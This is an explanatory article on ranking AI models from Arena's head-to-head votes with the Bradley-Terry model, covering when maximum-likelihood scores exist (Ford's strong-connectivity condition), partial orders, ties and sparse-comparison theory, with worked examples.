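# Ranking AI models from head-to-head votes: when the Bradley-Terry order exists, when it does not, and what penalties do to it

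## How votes between two models become a ranking

Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of AI models and vote for the ones they prefer. It turns the votes into leaderboards, which rank models by a numerical score. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. People use the leaderboards to choose a model, and developers use the votes to test new versions before release, as the programmer Clayton points out in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*.

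The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things that people compare two at a time. A typical voter sees only a handful of models, and some pairs never meet, so the formula has to combine many partial comparisons. It can do this only if the recorded wins link all the models in a certain way. If they don't, the votes determine only part of the order, and the leaderboard's software determines the rest by other means, mainly penalties that pull the scores closer together.

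### The battle

In a battle, a visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the site shows both answers without the models' names. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The visitor can then continue the conversation, but according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Each battle therefore gives the ranking one vote on two answers to the same prompt, consisting of the two models' names and a win, loss or tie.

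According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude any vote that a visitor casts after seeing the models' names, and all votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves.

On 22 November 2026, the Text Arena, the leaderboard for everyday chat, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The platform also has leaderboards for images, video, web development and more. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform had over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026.

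Nine million votes among 427 models average about 100 for each of the 90,951 possible pairs, but the votes are not spread evenly. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, publicly available models usually have equal chances of selection, but new and leading models can get extra battles. Arena also retires models, for instance when a newer one in the same series comes out, so a model that left the site in 2024 cannot have been compared there with one that arrived in 2026. A new model can join the list after as few as 1,000 votes, which, if spread evenly, would be two or three against each of the 426 other models.

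### Why a plain win rate is unfair

The obvious way to rank models is by the share of battles each has won. Take three models, A, B and C, with these invented results:

| Pair | Battles | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 41 | 29 |
| A and C | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B and C | 120 | 91 | 29 |

A has won 48 of its 80 battles, or 60%. B has won 120 of 190, or 63%, and C has won 32 of 130, or 25%. B has the highest win rate, even though A won most of the battles between the two. B's rate is higher because nearly two thirds of its battles were against C, the weakest of the three, which A rarely faced. A leaderboard that used win rates would reward models for facing weak opponents, and on a site that gives leading models extra battles, the mix of opponents differs a lot from model to model.

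### The Bradley-Terry formula

The remedy is to give each model a score θ and let the chance of a win depend on the scores of both sides:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A model is less likely to beat a strong opponent than a weak one, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more when the scores are estimated from the results.

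The same formula has an older form that is easier for mental arithmetic. If we define a model's strength as exp(θ), the chance that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For example, a model with four times its opponent's strength wins four battles in five.

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 in a paper on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023). Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system from chess. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

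Hamilton and colleagues collect many justifications for Bradley-Terry, and the most useful one here concerns odds. Suppose A is a 4-to-3 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A must be a 4-to-1 favourite against C. If odds multiply this way for every three models, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. This rule lets us score two models that have never met, provided a chain of other battles connects them.

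It is also a strong assumption, because it rules out three models that tend to beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites work arguing that some real comparisons are less regular than the formula requires.

### Fitting the scores

A leaderboard has the votes and needs the scores. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result. The product of all these probabilities is the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes it as large as possible. A product of millions of numbers below one is too small for a computer to handle, so programmers maximise its logarithm, which has its peak in the same place and is a sum:

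log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and the sum runs over every pair in both directions. For the three invented models, the sum has six terms, starting with 41 × log P(A beats B) and 29 × log P(B beats A).

To find the peak, consider what happens when i's score rises slightly. The term log P(i beats j) grows at the rate 1 − P(i beats j), and the term log P(j beats i) falls at the rate P(i beats j). Multiply each by its number of wins, add them up, and the result for that pair is

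wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between the two. The first part is the number of wins i really had over j. The second is the number the formula predicts. At the peak no small change in any score helps, so these differences must add up to zero over each model's opponents. In other words, at the maximum every model's expected wins equal its observed wins.

For the invented votes, strengths in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1 meet this condition:

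| Pair | Observed wins | Fitted chance for the first | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 41 and 29 | 4/7 | 40 and 30 |
| A and C | 7 and 3 | 4/5 | 8 and 2 |
| B and C | 91 and 29 | 3/4 | 90 and 30 |

The fitted win counts are off by one battle in every pair, but each model's total matches the actual total of 48 wins for A, 120 for B and 32 for C. A now ranks first, although B still has the higher win rate.

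Zermelo also had an iterative method for finding such numbers. It starts every model at a strength of 1. In each round, it divides the number of battles a model fought with each opponent by the sum of their two current strengths, adds up the results, and divides the model's wins by that total to get its new strength. The first round gives 1.20 for A, 1.26 for B and 0.49 for C, which are double their win rates. The second round gives 1.40, 1.24 and 0.43. A overtakes B because the calculation now accounts for C's weakness, and further rounds settle towards 4 : 3 : 1.

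If the number of votes between each pair of models is fixed, the scores depend only on each model's total number of wins. The scores would have been the same if the three results had been 40–30, 8–2 and 90–30. Statisticians call the totals a sufficient statistic, meaning that the individual results add nothing to the estimate.

Arena also reweights battles in its fit to correct for selecting pairs unevenly. Each term of the sum then has a weight, and weighted wins replace wins in the argument above. Reweighting can correct for pairs that met too seldom, but not for pairs that never met, because the sum has no terms for them.

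### The same fit as a logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers, and the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of it. Each battle becomes a row with one column per model. The row has +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. With the three invented models the possible rows are:

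| Battle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| A against C | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| B against C | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Logistic regression multiplies each entry in a row by an unknown coefficient, adds the results and puts the sum through the curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the coefficients are the scores, the sum for the first row is A's score minus B's, and the curve gives the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. The two methods therefore have the same likelihood and the same best scores. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* reverses the signs, with −1 for the first player, which only changes whose win is recorded as a 1. Any general statistics package can fit a leaderboard this way, and Arena's programmers at first used one.

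These leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win for each model. If A won 40 battles, B won 28 and 2 were tied, A would get 41 wins and B 29, as in the invented votes. Some regression packages accept only 0 or 1 as an outcome, so Arena's programmers, according to Clayton, entered every battle twice, marking one copy of each tie as a win and the other as a loss. Doubling the data doubles the log-likelihood everywhere, so its peak stays in the same place as long as the fit includes no penalty.

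### From scores to Arena points

Every row in the regression table sums to zero, so adding the same number to all the scores changes no prediction. The votes therefore determine only the differences between scores, and getting definite numbers requires choosing a zero point. Fang and colleagues list two common choices, setting one reference model's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Either choice shifts every score by the same amount, so the order and the gaps stay the same.

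Arena points follow the convention of chess ratings, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They are Bradley-Terry scores multiplied by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, plus a constant. If C is fixed at 1,000 points, B gets 1,191 and A gets 1,241. The 50-point gap between A and B corresponds to the 4-to-3 odds.

The gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are smaller than that. On 22 November 2026, Arena listed Gemini 4 Carbon first in the Text Arena with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. With a seven-point lead, Carbon should win about 51% of battles between the two, with ties split evenly. It should win only about 55% against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points. These percentages only approximate the shares of raw votes, because Arena extends the formula to adjust for the style of the answers.

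### Two graphs of the same votes

Whether votes can determine a ranking depends on which models they link. Two diagrams show these links, each with one point per model.

The comparison graph has a line between any two models that have been compared in a battle, whatever the result. The graph is connected if a path of lines joins every pair of models. If two models had been compared only with each other, they would form a separate component, and the votes would give no evidence of whether they rank above or below the others.

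The win graph has an arrow from model i to model j if i has beaten j at least once. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so it gives an arrow in both directions. The graph is strongly connected if every model can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

Suppose a fourth model, D, joins the invented votes, meets only C, and wins all five of their matchups. The comparison graph is connected, because it now has a line between C and D. In the win graph, arrows run both ways between each pair of A, B and C, because each has beaten the other two. D's only arrow points to C, so there is a path from D to every other model but no path back. The win graph therefore has two strong components, one with A, B and C and the other with D alone. A single tie or loss for D against C would join them.

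The rule for fitting scores cannot give D a finite score because D is undefeated. Its expected wins would have to equal five out of five, but under the Bradley-Terry formula no finite lead makes a win certain. Hamilton and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming a condition that L. R. Ford stated in 1957, which amounts to requiring a strongly connected win graph.

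## The exact conditions for a maximum likelihood ranking

Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores that maximise the likelihood exist, and are unique apart from a common shift, if and only if the win graph is strongly connected.

Ford's condition is that however we divide the models into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives both this version and the one based on paths, and the two are equivalent. If a path of wins leads from every model to every other, some win must cross each split in each direction. If there is no path from X to Y, take the group containing X and every model X can reach. No model in that group has beaten a model outside it, because X could then reach that model too, so Ford's condition fails.

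Ford worked with strengths, but Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, showed that the theorem holds equally for the scores θ, whichever of the usual ways we fix the zero point. According to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Zermelo had proved before Ford, in 1929, that the likelihood has a single peak when the win graph is strongly connected.

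The condition depends only on which arrows are present, and a single win is enough to create one. Arena's reweighting therefore doesn't affect the condition as long as every weight is positive.

### The proof

If no arrow enters a group G, meaning that no outsider has ever beaten a member of G, then raising every score in G by the same amount never lowers the likelihood. The outcomes of battles within G and among the outsiders keep the same probabilities, because the score gaps within each side don't change. Members of G won every battle between the two sides, and each of those wins becomes more probable.

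If there was at least one battle between the two sides, raising G always raises the likelihood, so no best fit exists. If there was none, changing G leaves the likelihood the same, so any best fit is one of infinitely many.

Now suppose the win graph is strongly connected. Let n be the number of models and S the gap between the highest score and the lowest. Follow the arrows from the lowest model to the highest. The path needs at most n − 1 arrows, and the scores along it climb by S in total, so at least one arrow climbs by S/(n − 1) or more. That arrow is an upset, a win over an opponent whose score was at least S/(n − 1) higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm of its probability is below −S/(n − 1). Every other term in the log-likelihood is negative too, so

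log-likelihood < −S/(n − 1)

(If the upset counts as only half a win because of a tie, the bound is half as large.) The log-likelihood therefore falls without limit as the scores spread out in any direction. The only exception is adding the same constant to every score, which does not change S.

Equal scores give a log-likelihood of −N × ln 2, where N is the number of votes. Any scores with a spread above (n − 1) × N × ln 2 give a lower log-likelihood, so we can limit the search to a closed, bounded range. The log-likelihood is continuous, so it has a maximum on that range. For the 200 invented votes between A, B and C, the limit is 277 and the fitted spread is only about 1.4, but any finite limit is enough for the proof.

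The maximum likelihood scores are also unique, up to a constant added to every score. Suppose two sets of scores both maximize the likelihood. The log-probability of a win, plotted against the score gap, bends downwards everywhere, so its value halfway between two different gaps is higher than the average of its values at those gaps. If the two sets gave different gaps for any pair that has met, their average would therefore have a higher likelihood than either, which is impossible. The two sets must agree on the gap between every pair that has met. Chains of such pairs link all the models, so the sets agree on every gap.

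The uniqueness argument uses only the edges of the comparison graph, while the existence argument also needs their directions. Hunter therefore proves them as separate lemmas, which shows that the fit can fail either because no maximum exists or because the maximum is not unique.

### Too many best fits, or none

Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, C and D have each beaten the other once, and no other pair has been compared. The likelihood is highest when A and B have equal scores and C and D have equal scores. Each of the four votes then has probability 1/2, so the likelihood is 1/16. A best fit therefore exists, but it is not unique, because the likelihood is still 1/16 whether A and B are level with C and D, 1,000 points above them, or 1,000 points below.

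If A also beats C once, the likelihood becomes 1/16 times the probability that A beats C. That probability keeps rising as the strengths of A and B increase relative to those of C and D. The likelihood therefore approaches 1/16 but never reaches it, so no best fit exists.

| Votes | Does a best fit exist? | Is it unique? |
|---|---|---|
| The win graph is strongly connected | Yes | Yes, apart from a common shift |
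| Separate groups, each strongly connected, with no battles between them | Yes | No, because each group can shift on its own |
| Two groups have met, and one won every battle | No | There is nothing to be unique |

Authors often conflate these failures. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, lists groups that never play one another among the causes of infinite gaps. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, write that the estimate does not exist when the comparison graph is disconnected. Newman writes that the likelihood has no maximum whenever the win graph is not strongly connected. The four votes above are a counterexample to all three statements, taken literally. Fang and colleagues give separate conditions for identifiability and finiteness. The scores are identifiable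 if the comparison graph is connected and the zero point is fixed, and the estimates are finite if the win graph is strongly connected.

The distinction matters for a leaderboard because an infinite gap still places one model above the other. A's win over C is evidence, even if weak, that A is better. If two groups have no battles between them, there is no evidence about how they compare, and more votes within each group won't provide any.

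The two failures also look different on a computer. With one-way results, the scores keep growing until the program reaches its iteration limit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call one-way results the usual reason for reaching that limit. With separate groups, the program can stop normally and print ordinary-looking scores, even though the gap between the groups depends on the starting values. To remove this dependence, we have to fix one zero point per group, as *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) notes.

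A careful program therefore tests for both. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), a study of how to choose battles when models compete on several objectives, describes a program that refits with a stronger penalty if the calculation fails to converge, if a score is not finite or lies more than 20 from zero, or if the comparison graph is disconnected.

### The undefeated model

Glickman uses the smallest example of a one-way result, a player who wins five games out of five against a single opponent. In the invented votes, D has the same record against C:

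| D's lead over C | In Arena points | Chance that D wins one battle | Chance that D wins all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 73.1% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 521 | 95.3% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 869 | 99.3% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 1,737 | 99.995% | 99.98% |

The last column never stops rising, but it rises very little after a lead of 5. As Glickman points out, the infinite estimate describes the likelihood correctly but predicts poorly, since five wins don't show that D will never lose.

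Under Zermelo's method, the gap between D and C grows with every round. D won all five of its battles with C, so each round replaces D's strength with the sum of D's strength and C's. After 1,000 rounds D is roughly 1,000 times as strong as C, a lead of about 1,200 Arena points. After a million rounds the lead is about 2,400 points. The reported lead therefore depends on when the program stops. Newman gives a different update that sends an undefeated player's strength to infinity in a single step, which makes the problem obvious.

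As D's score grows without limit, C's expected wins against D shrink to zero, which matches its actual number of wins against D. The battles with D then drop out of C's sum, and A, B and C settle at 4 : 3 : 1, the same ratio as before D was added.

A model with no wins and no ties has the opposite problem: its score falls without limit. Both problems occur in real competitions. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, could not fit the 2008 season of the American National Football League by ordinary maximum likelihood, because the Detroit Lions lost every game. Hunter had the same problem when he applied an extension of the model for races to the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American motor-racing series. Four of the 87 drivers came last in every race they entered, so he removed them, and the remaining 83 met the condition. Removal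 doesn't always work, because if a model's only loss was to D, removing D leaves that model undefeated.

Checking for undefeated and winless models is not a sufficient test, either. In the example where A has beaten C and each pair has traded wins, all four models have at least one win and one loss, but neither model in C's pair has beaten a model in A's pair.

### Pairs that never met

If arrows link two models indirectly in both directions, the votes determine the gap between them even if the two have never met. If all ten battles between A and C are deleted from the invented votes, A has still beaten B 41 times out of 70, and B has beaten C 91 times out of 120. The fitted odds are 41 to 29 for A over B and 91 to 29 for B over C. Multiplying them makes A about a 4.4-to-1 favourite against C, a gap of 259 Arena points, compared with 241 when the ten battles were included.

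Ford's condition can hold even when few of the possible pairs have met. If 427 models were arranged in a circle and each had beaten only the neighbour on its left, 427 votes would make the win graph strongly connected, even though more than 90,000 pairs had never met. The best fit would give every model the same score, since each would have one win and one loss, but that ranking should not be trusted. Ford's condition guarantees that the best-fitting scores exist but does not guarantee their accuracy.

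A simpler condition is enough for many well-used leaderboards. If the comparison graph is connected and every pair that has met has wins in both directions, the win graph must be strongly connected, because each line in the comparison graph becomes two opposite arrows (*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). This condition is stricter than the theorem requires, since the circle of 427 satisfies the theorem even though no pair in it has wins in both directions.

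### What the votes still determine

When the condition fails, the votes usually still determine a good deal. Butler and Whelan worked out how much. For each pair of models, they ask whether a path of arrows leads from one to the other:

| Paths between i and j | Fitted chance that i beats j |
|---|---|
| Both ways | Between 0 and 1 |
| Only from i to j | 1 |
| Only from j to i | 0 |
| Neither way | Undetermined |

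Two models belong to the same strong component when there are paths between them in both directions. Within a component, the votes determine finite gaps between the models' scores, and we can calculate these gaps from that component's battles alone.

If there is a path from i to j but none back, the path must cross from one component to another. All the battles between those two components went the same way, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between them grows. The gaps inside components stay finite and cannot cancel this growing gap. The fitted chance that i beats j is therefore 1, even if the two have never met. If there is no path in either direction, we can make the gap between i and j as large as we like in favour of either model and still approach the same maximum likelihood.

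The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. Models within a component have ordinary scores, but for two models in different components, we know at most which one ranks higher.

Butler and Whelan derived these rules from earlier work on logistic regression, where the same problem is called separation. Votes are completely separated if we can choose scores under which the higher-scored model won every battle. In the win graph, this means that no path of arrows returns to its starting point. Votes are quasi-completely separated if some battles fit that pattern and the rest were between models that must be given equal scores. The votes for A, B, C and D are quasi-completely separated because D never lost, while A, B and C beat one another. Users who see a separation warning from a regression package may not realize that it concerns an undefeated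 model.

### An example with five models

Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D. A has also beaten C once, and a fifth model, E, has beaten D once. There are no other votes. The strong components are A with B, C with D, and E alone. These are the fitted chances that the model in the row beats the model in the column:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
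| A | – | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| B | 1/2 | – | 1 | 1 | ? |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1/2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| E | ? | ? | 1 | 1 | – |

A, B and E all rank above C and D. B has never been compared with C or D, but it has beaten A, which has beaten C. The votes do not determine how E ranks against A or B.

For example, with C and D at zero, A and B at 5, and E at 10, the likelihood is 1/16 times the chance that A beats C times the chance that E beats D, or about 0.0621. Moving A and B to 10 and E to 5 reverses the order at the top but leaves the likelihood exactly the same. If A had beaten C fifty times, the two likelihoods would differ at these scores, but both would still approach the same limit as the scores grew, and the table would not change.

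A single extra vote would settle the matter, and it need not be a vote between E and its rivals:

| Extra vote | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| E beats A | E, then A and B, then C and D |
| A beats E | A and B, then E, then C and D |
| D beats E | A and B, then C, D and E in one component |
| C beats A | E, then A, B, C and D in one component |

In the last row, E moves above A and B without taking part in the battle. C's win puts A and B within a finite distance of C and D, while E remains infinitely far above D. The logic is sound, but E's first place depends on one win over D, so another visitor's vote could undo it.

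A tie between A and C also joins A, B, C and D into one component. If the tie counts as half a win for each model, A's record against C changes from 1–0 to 1.5–0.5. The gap between them falls from infinity to ln 3, or 191 Arena points, and A's fitted chance of beating C falls from 100% to 75%. E is still undefeated, so it remains infinitely far ahead. If E and D then tie, all five models are in one component and E's record against D becomes 1.5–0.5. This puts E level with A and B, 191 points above C and D.

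For readers who want a single list, Butler and Whelan suggest ranking models by round-robin winning percentage, which is a model's average fitted chance of beating each of the others, with every undetermined chance set to 1/2. In the original example with six votes, A, B and E all get 75%, and C and D get 12.5%. But E ties with A and B only because its undetermined chances were set to 1/2, and Butler and Whelan call such an ordering "somewhat arbitrary". A model with many undetermined chances ends up near the middle of the list because so little is known about it.

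### A partial order over a football season

Butler and Whelan tried their method on the 1998 season of the Western Athletic Conference, an American college football league with 16 teams in two divisions. Each team played every other team in its own division but only one team from the other, much as on a leaderboard where models are mostly compared within their own group.

Before 18 October most teams had played only three conference games, and the partial order left many pairs of teams unordered. San Diego State and Wyoming had both won three out of three, but Wyoming had a round-robin percentage of 96.7% and San Diego State only 60%. All of San Diego State's wins had come against teams that had lost every game, so it ranked above those three teams, but its relation to the other twelve was undetermined. Each of those twelve counted as a half, which lowered its average.

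Every team played once in the following week. Four of the eight results left the partial order unchanged because the winner was already above the loser or in the same component. In two others, neither team had been above the other, and the winner moved above the loser. In one of these, San Diego State beat Utah, and its percentage rose to 96.7%. The last two games were upsets, in which a team beat an opponent above it. Upsets do the most to make a full ranking possible because they create a path back, which merges the two teams' components and any between them into one.

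By the end of the season, 13 of the 16 teams formed one component with finite gaps between their ratings. The other three, New Mexico, Nevada-Las Vegas and Hawaii, ranked below it because none of them had beaten any of the 13. New Mexico's only win was over Hawaii, so it ranked above Hawaii. Nevada-Las Vegas had lost all eight of its games and had played neither of the other two, so the results did not determine its place among the bottom three.

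### Ties as a separate outcome

Ties make Ford's condition much easier to meet, because each tie adds an arrow in each direction between the two models. They are also common, making up over a third of Chatbot Arena's data according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025).

Counting a tie as half a win is a shortcut, because the Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes. Butler and Whelan think it can work well for estimating strengths, though not for estimating probabilities. Other models give ties a probability of their own. In the one Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportion

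πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

where π is a model's strength, exp(θ), and ν is a number that controls how common ties are.

In Davidson's model, a tie doesn't always keep a gap finite. Suppose models i and j have met twice, with one win for i and one tie. Counting the tie as half a win for each gives a record of 1.5–0.5 and a gap of 191 points. Davidson's model fits the two results best when i has a 1/2 chance of winning, a 1/2 chance of tying and no chance of losing, which requires both the gap and ν to grow without limit. Butler and Whelan find that, in general, when ties are a separate outcome, the fitted chance of one result can be zero while the other two remain possible, so their procedure has to track two entries for each model instead of one.

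This problem disappears if the votes also contain a loop of wins, such as two models that have beaten each other. An infinite ν would make those wins impossible, so ν must stay finite. With ν finite, an infinite gap between two tied models would make their tie impossible, so ties again act as arrows in both directions.

Hunter proved that Davidson's model has a finite best fit if the wins alone make the graph strongly connected and there is at least one tie. He left open whether these conditions are necessary. A small example shows that they are not. Suppose A and B beat each other once, and A and C tie once. C has no wins, so the wins alone don't make the graph strongly connected, but the best fit is finite, with three equal strengths and ν = 1.

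Butler and Whelan also let each competitor have its own tendency to tie. In their example, each pair of three teams plays four times. The first team beats the third four times, the third beats the second twice and ties with it twice, and the second beats the first once and ties with it three times. With a single tie parameter ν for all teams, every fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the second team ranks above the third. With separate tie parameters, the fitted probability of a tie between the first and third teams is zero, and the third team ranks above the second. How the model treats ties can therefore change both the order and whether finite scores exist.

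### When the fit includes more than scores

Ford's theorem covers a fit whose only unknowns are the models' scores. With extra unknowns, a strongly connected win graph may not be enough to guarantee a unique, finite fit. One such unknown is an advantage for the answer shown on the left, similar to home advantage in sport. Suppose two models meet twice, swapping sides, and the one on the left wins both times. Each has beaten the other once, so the win graph is strongly connected, and a fit with scores alone rates them equal. If the fit also includes a left-side advantage, the probability it gives to both votes approaches 1 as that advantage grows without limit. This happens for any finite gap between the models' scores, so the votes no longer determine which model is better.

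Butler and Whelan show the same effect with four teams and five games. Four of the results have fitted chances of 1/2 without home advantage, but all five have fitted chances of 1 when it is added to the model. Hunter gives a stronger condition that is sufficient for the model with home advantage. It requires that, however the teams are split into two groups, each group has beaten the other both at home and away.

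Arena's fit adjusts for answer style, so a strongly connected win graph is still necessary for finite, unique scores but no longer sufficient. The votes must also rule out any combination of scores and style effects that favours the winner, or at least does not favour the loser, in every battle.

### Checking the win graph

For the plain fit, Ford's condition is easy to check before calculating any scores. One pass through the votes is enough to list which models have beaten which. Starting from any model, one search follows the arrows forwards to find every model it can reach, and a second follows them backwards to find every model that can reach it. If both searches find all the models, the graph is strongly connected. If not, the models found by both form the starting model's strong component.

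Butler and Whelan used a method that finds every path between every pair, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of models. For 427 models that is about 78 million steps, which is no problem for a modern computer. A standard algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all the strong components in time proportional to the number of models plus the number of arrows. With 427 models there can be at most 181,902 arrows, no matter how many votes were cast.

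## How often the conditions fail, and what happens close to failure

We can check Ford's condition only after collecting the votes. The probability that the votes satisfy it depends on how strong the models are, how many battles there are and which models are paired.

The simplest way to fail is for a good model to win all its early battles. A model that wins each battle with probability p has a chance of pᵏ of winning k in a row:

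| Chance of winning each battle | Undefeated after 10 | Undefeated after 20 | Undefeated after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.00006% |
| 55% | 0.3% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |

These figures assume no ties. Where ties are possible, p is the chance of an outright win. By the time a model has 1,000 votes, the minimum for joining Arena's list, an undefeated record is practically impossible. The risk is in small sets of votes, such as a new leaderboard or a category for a rare language, and it grows with the number of models. If 100 new models each have 20 battles against older models, with a 75% chance of winning each battle, the chance that at least one new model is undefeated is 27%.

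### When every pair has met, and when few have

Statisticians have studied how the risk of failure changes as the number of models, n, grows. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, studied the case where every pair of models meets the same number of times. The usual theory does not apply because it assumes a fixed number of unknowns, while each new model adds an unknown score as well as new battles. Simons and Yao proved that the maximum likelihood scores still approach the true ones as n grows, and that the errors approach a normal distribution.

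Their proof requires a limit on M, the strongest model's strength divided by the weakest's. As Bong and Rinaldo restate the result, a finite best fit exists with probability approaching 1 if M grows more slowly than n/log n (all logarithms here are natural).

Most arenas cannot practically have every pair of models meet. *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each pair meets with the same small probability p, independently of the other pairs and of the models' strengths. In the simplest version, each pair meets at most once.

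If p is below about (log n)/n, some models will probably have no battles. A model misses all n − 1 opponents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is about exp(−np). The expected number of such models is therefore about n × exp(−np), which equals 1 when p = (log n)/n. For 427 models, this threshold is 1.4% of all pairs, or about six battles per model.

Every model also needs at least one win and one loss, which reaching the threshold does not ensure. Among equally strong models, the expected number without a win is about n × exp(−np/2), or √n at the threshold. With 1,000 models, that means about 32 without a win and another 32 without a loss. Han and colleagues simulated this density with 1,000 to 15,000 equally strong models, and Ford's condition failed in all 1,000 runs at each size. Doubling the density lowers the expected number of models without a win to one.

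Han and colleagues proved that a unique finite fit exists with probability approaching 1 if M × log n/(np) shrinks to zero. A wider spread of strengths therefore calls for more battles. Their simulations show how strong this effect is:

| Models (n) | Average battles per model | Failures if all are equal | Failures if M = √n | Failures if M = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 0.3% | 7% | 48% |
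| 200 | 14 | 26% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 33 | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| 500 | 23 | 1% | 56% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 56 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

For 500 models, M = √n corresponds to a range of 540 Arena points, and M = n to a range of 1,080. No run failed at any of these sizes and spreads when every pair was compared once.

Among equally strong models, nearly all failures happen because a single model lost or won every battle. If we count only those cases, the formula above gives failure rates of 27% for 200 models with 14 battles each and 1% for 500 models with 23, close to the simulated rates. Separated groups are rare when pairs meet at random. Real data can still need pruning, and before fitting the 2017 men's tennis season, Han and colleagues removed every player who had never won or never lost, which left 203 players.

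Han and colleagues needed a higher density, (log n)³/n, with M bounded, to prove that even the largest error in the scores shrinks to zero. Earlier proofs linked the most overrated model to the most underrated one through a shared opponent. Two models seldom share an opponent in a sparse design, so the new proof builds a set of models around each of these two by repeatedly adding opponents with similar errors. Once each set contains more than half the models, the sets must overlap, so the two extreme errors must be close.

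For very large n, a requirement of (log n)³/n is close to the minimum, but for 427 models it means 52% of all pairs, about 37 times the 1.4% threshold. According to Fang and colleagues, later proofs lowered the requirement to the order of log n/n.

### Fisher information and the comparison graph

Close to failure, a best fit exists, but the votes barely determine some of the gaps between models. Fisher information, the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, measures how well the votes determine those gaps. A sharper peak means a smaller likely error.

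For each pair, the slope of the log-likelihood (observed wins minus expected wins) falls as the gap between the two models widens, at the rate

nᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ × (1 − Pᵢⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of battles and Pᵢⱼ is the chance that i beats j. An even battle therefore contributes 0.25 to the information, a 90–10 battle 0.09 and a 99–1 battle only 0.01. A lopsided battle adds little because its result is nearly certain in advance.

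We can arrange these numbers in a matrix with one row and one column per model. The entry for two different models is the negative of the information from their battles, and each diagonal entry makes its row sum to zero. This matrix is the weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each line weighted by its information. Bong and Rinaldo build their proofs on this fact, as do Han, Tang and Xu (2024) in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*.

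The matrix is easier to read as an electrical network in which each line is a wire whose resistance is 1 divided by its information. In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two models equals the resistance between them. Resistances along a path add, and extra paths lower the total. In the invented votes among A, B and C, the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 52 Arena points. Deleting all ten battles between A and C raises it only to 56, because the path through B provides most of the information about that gap.

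Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, when each linked pair meets many times, the relative error in the estimated strengths scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. They also proved that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

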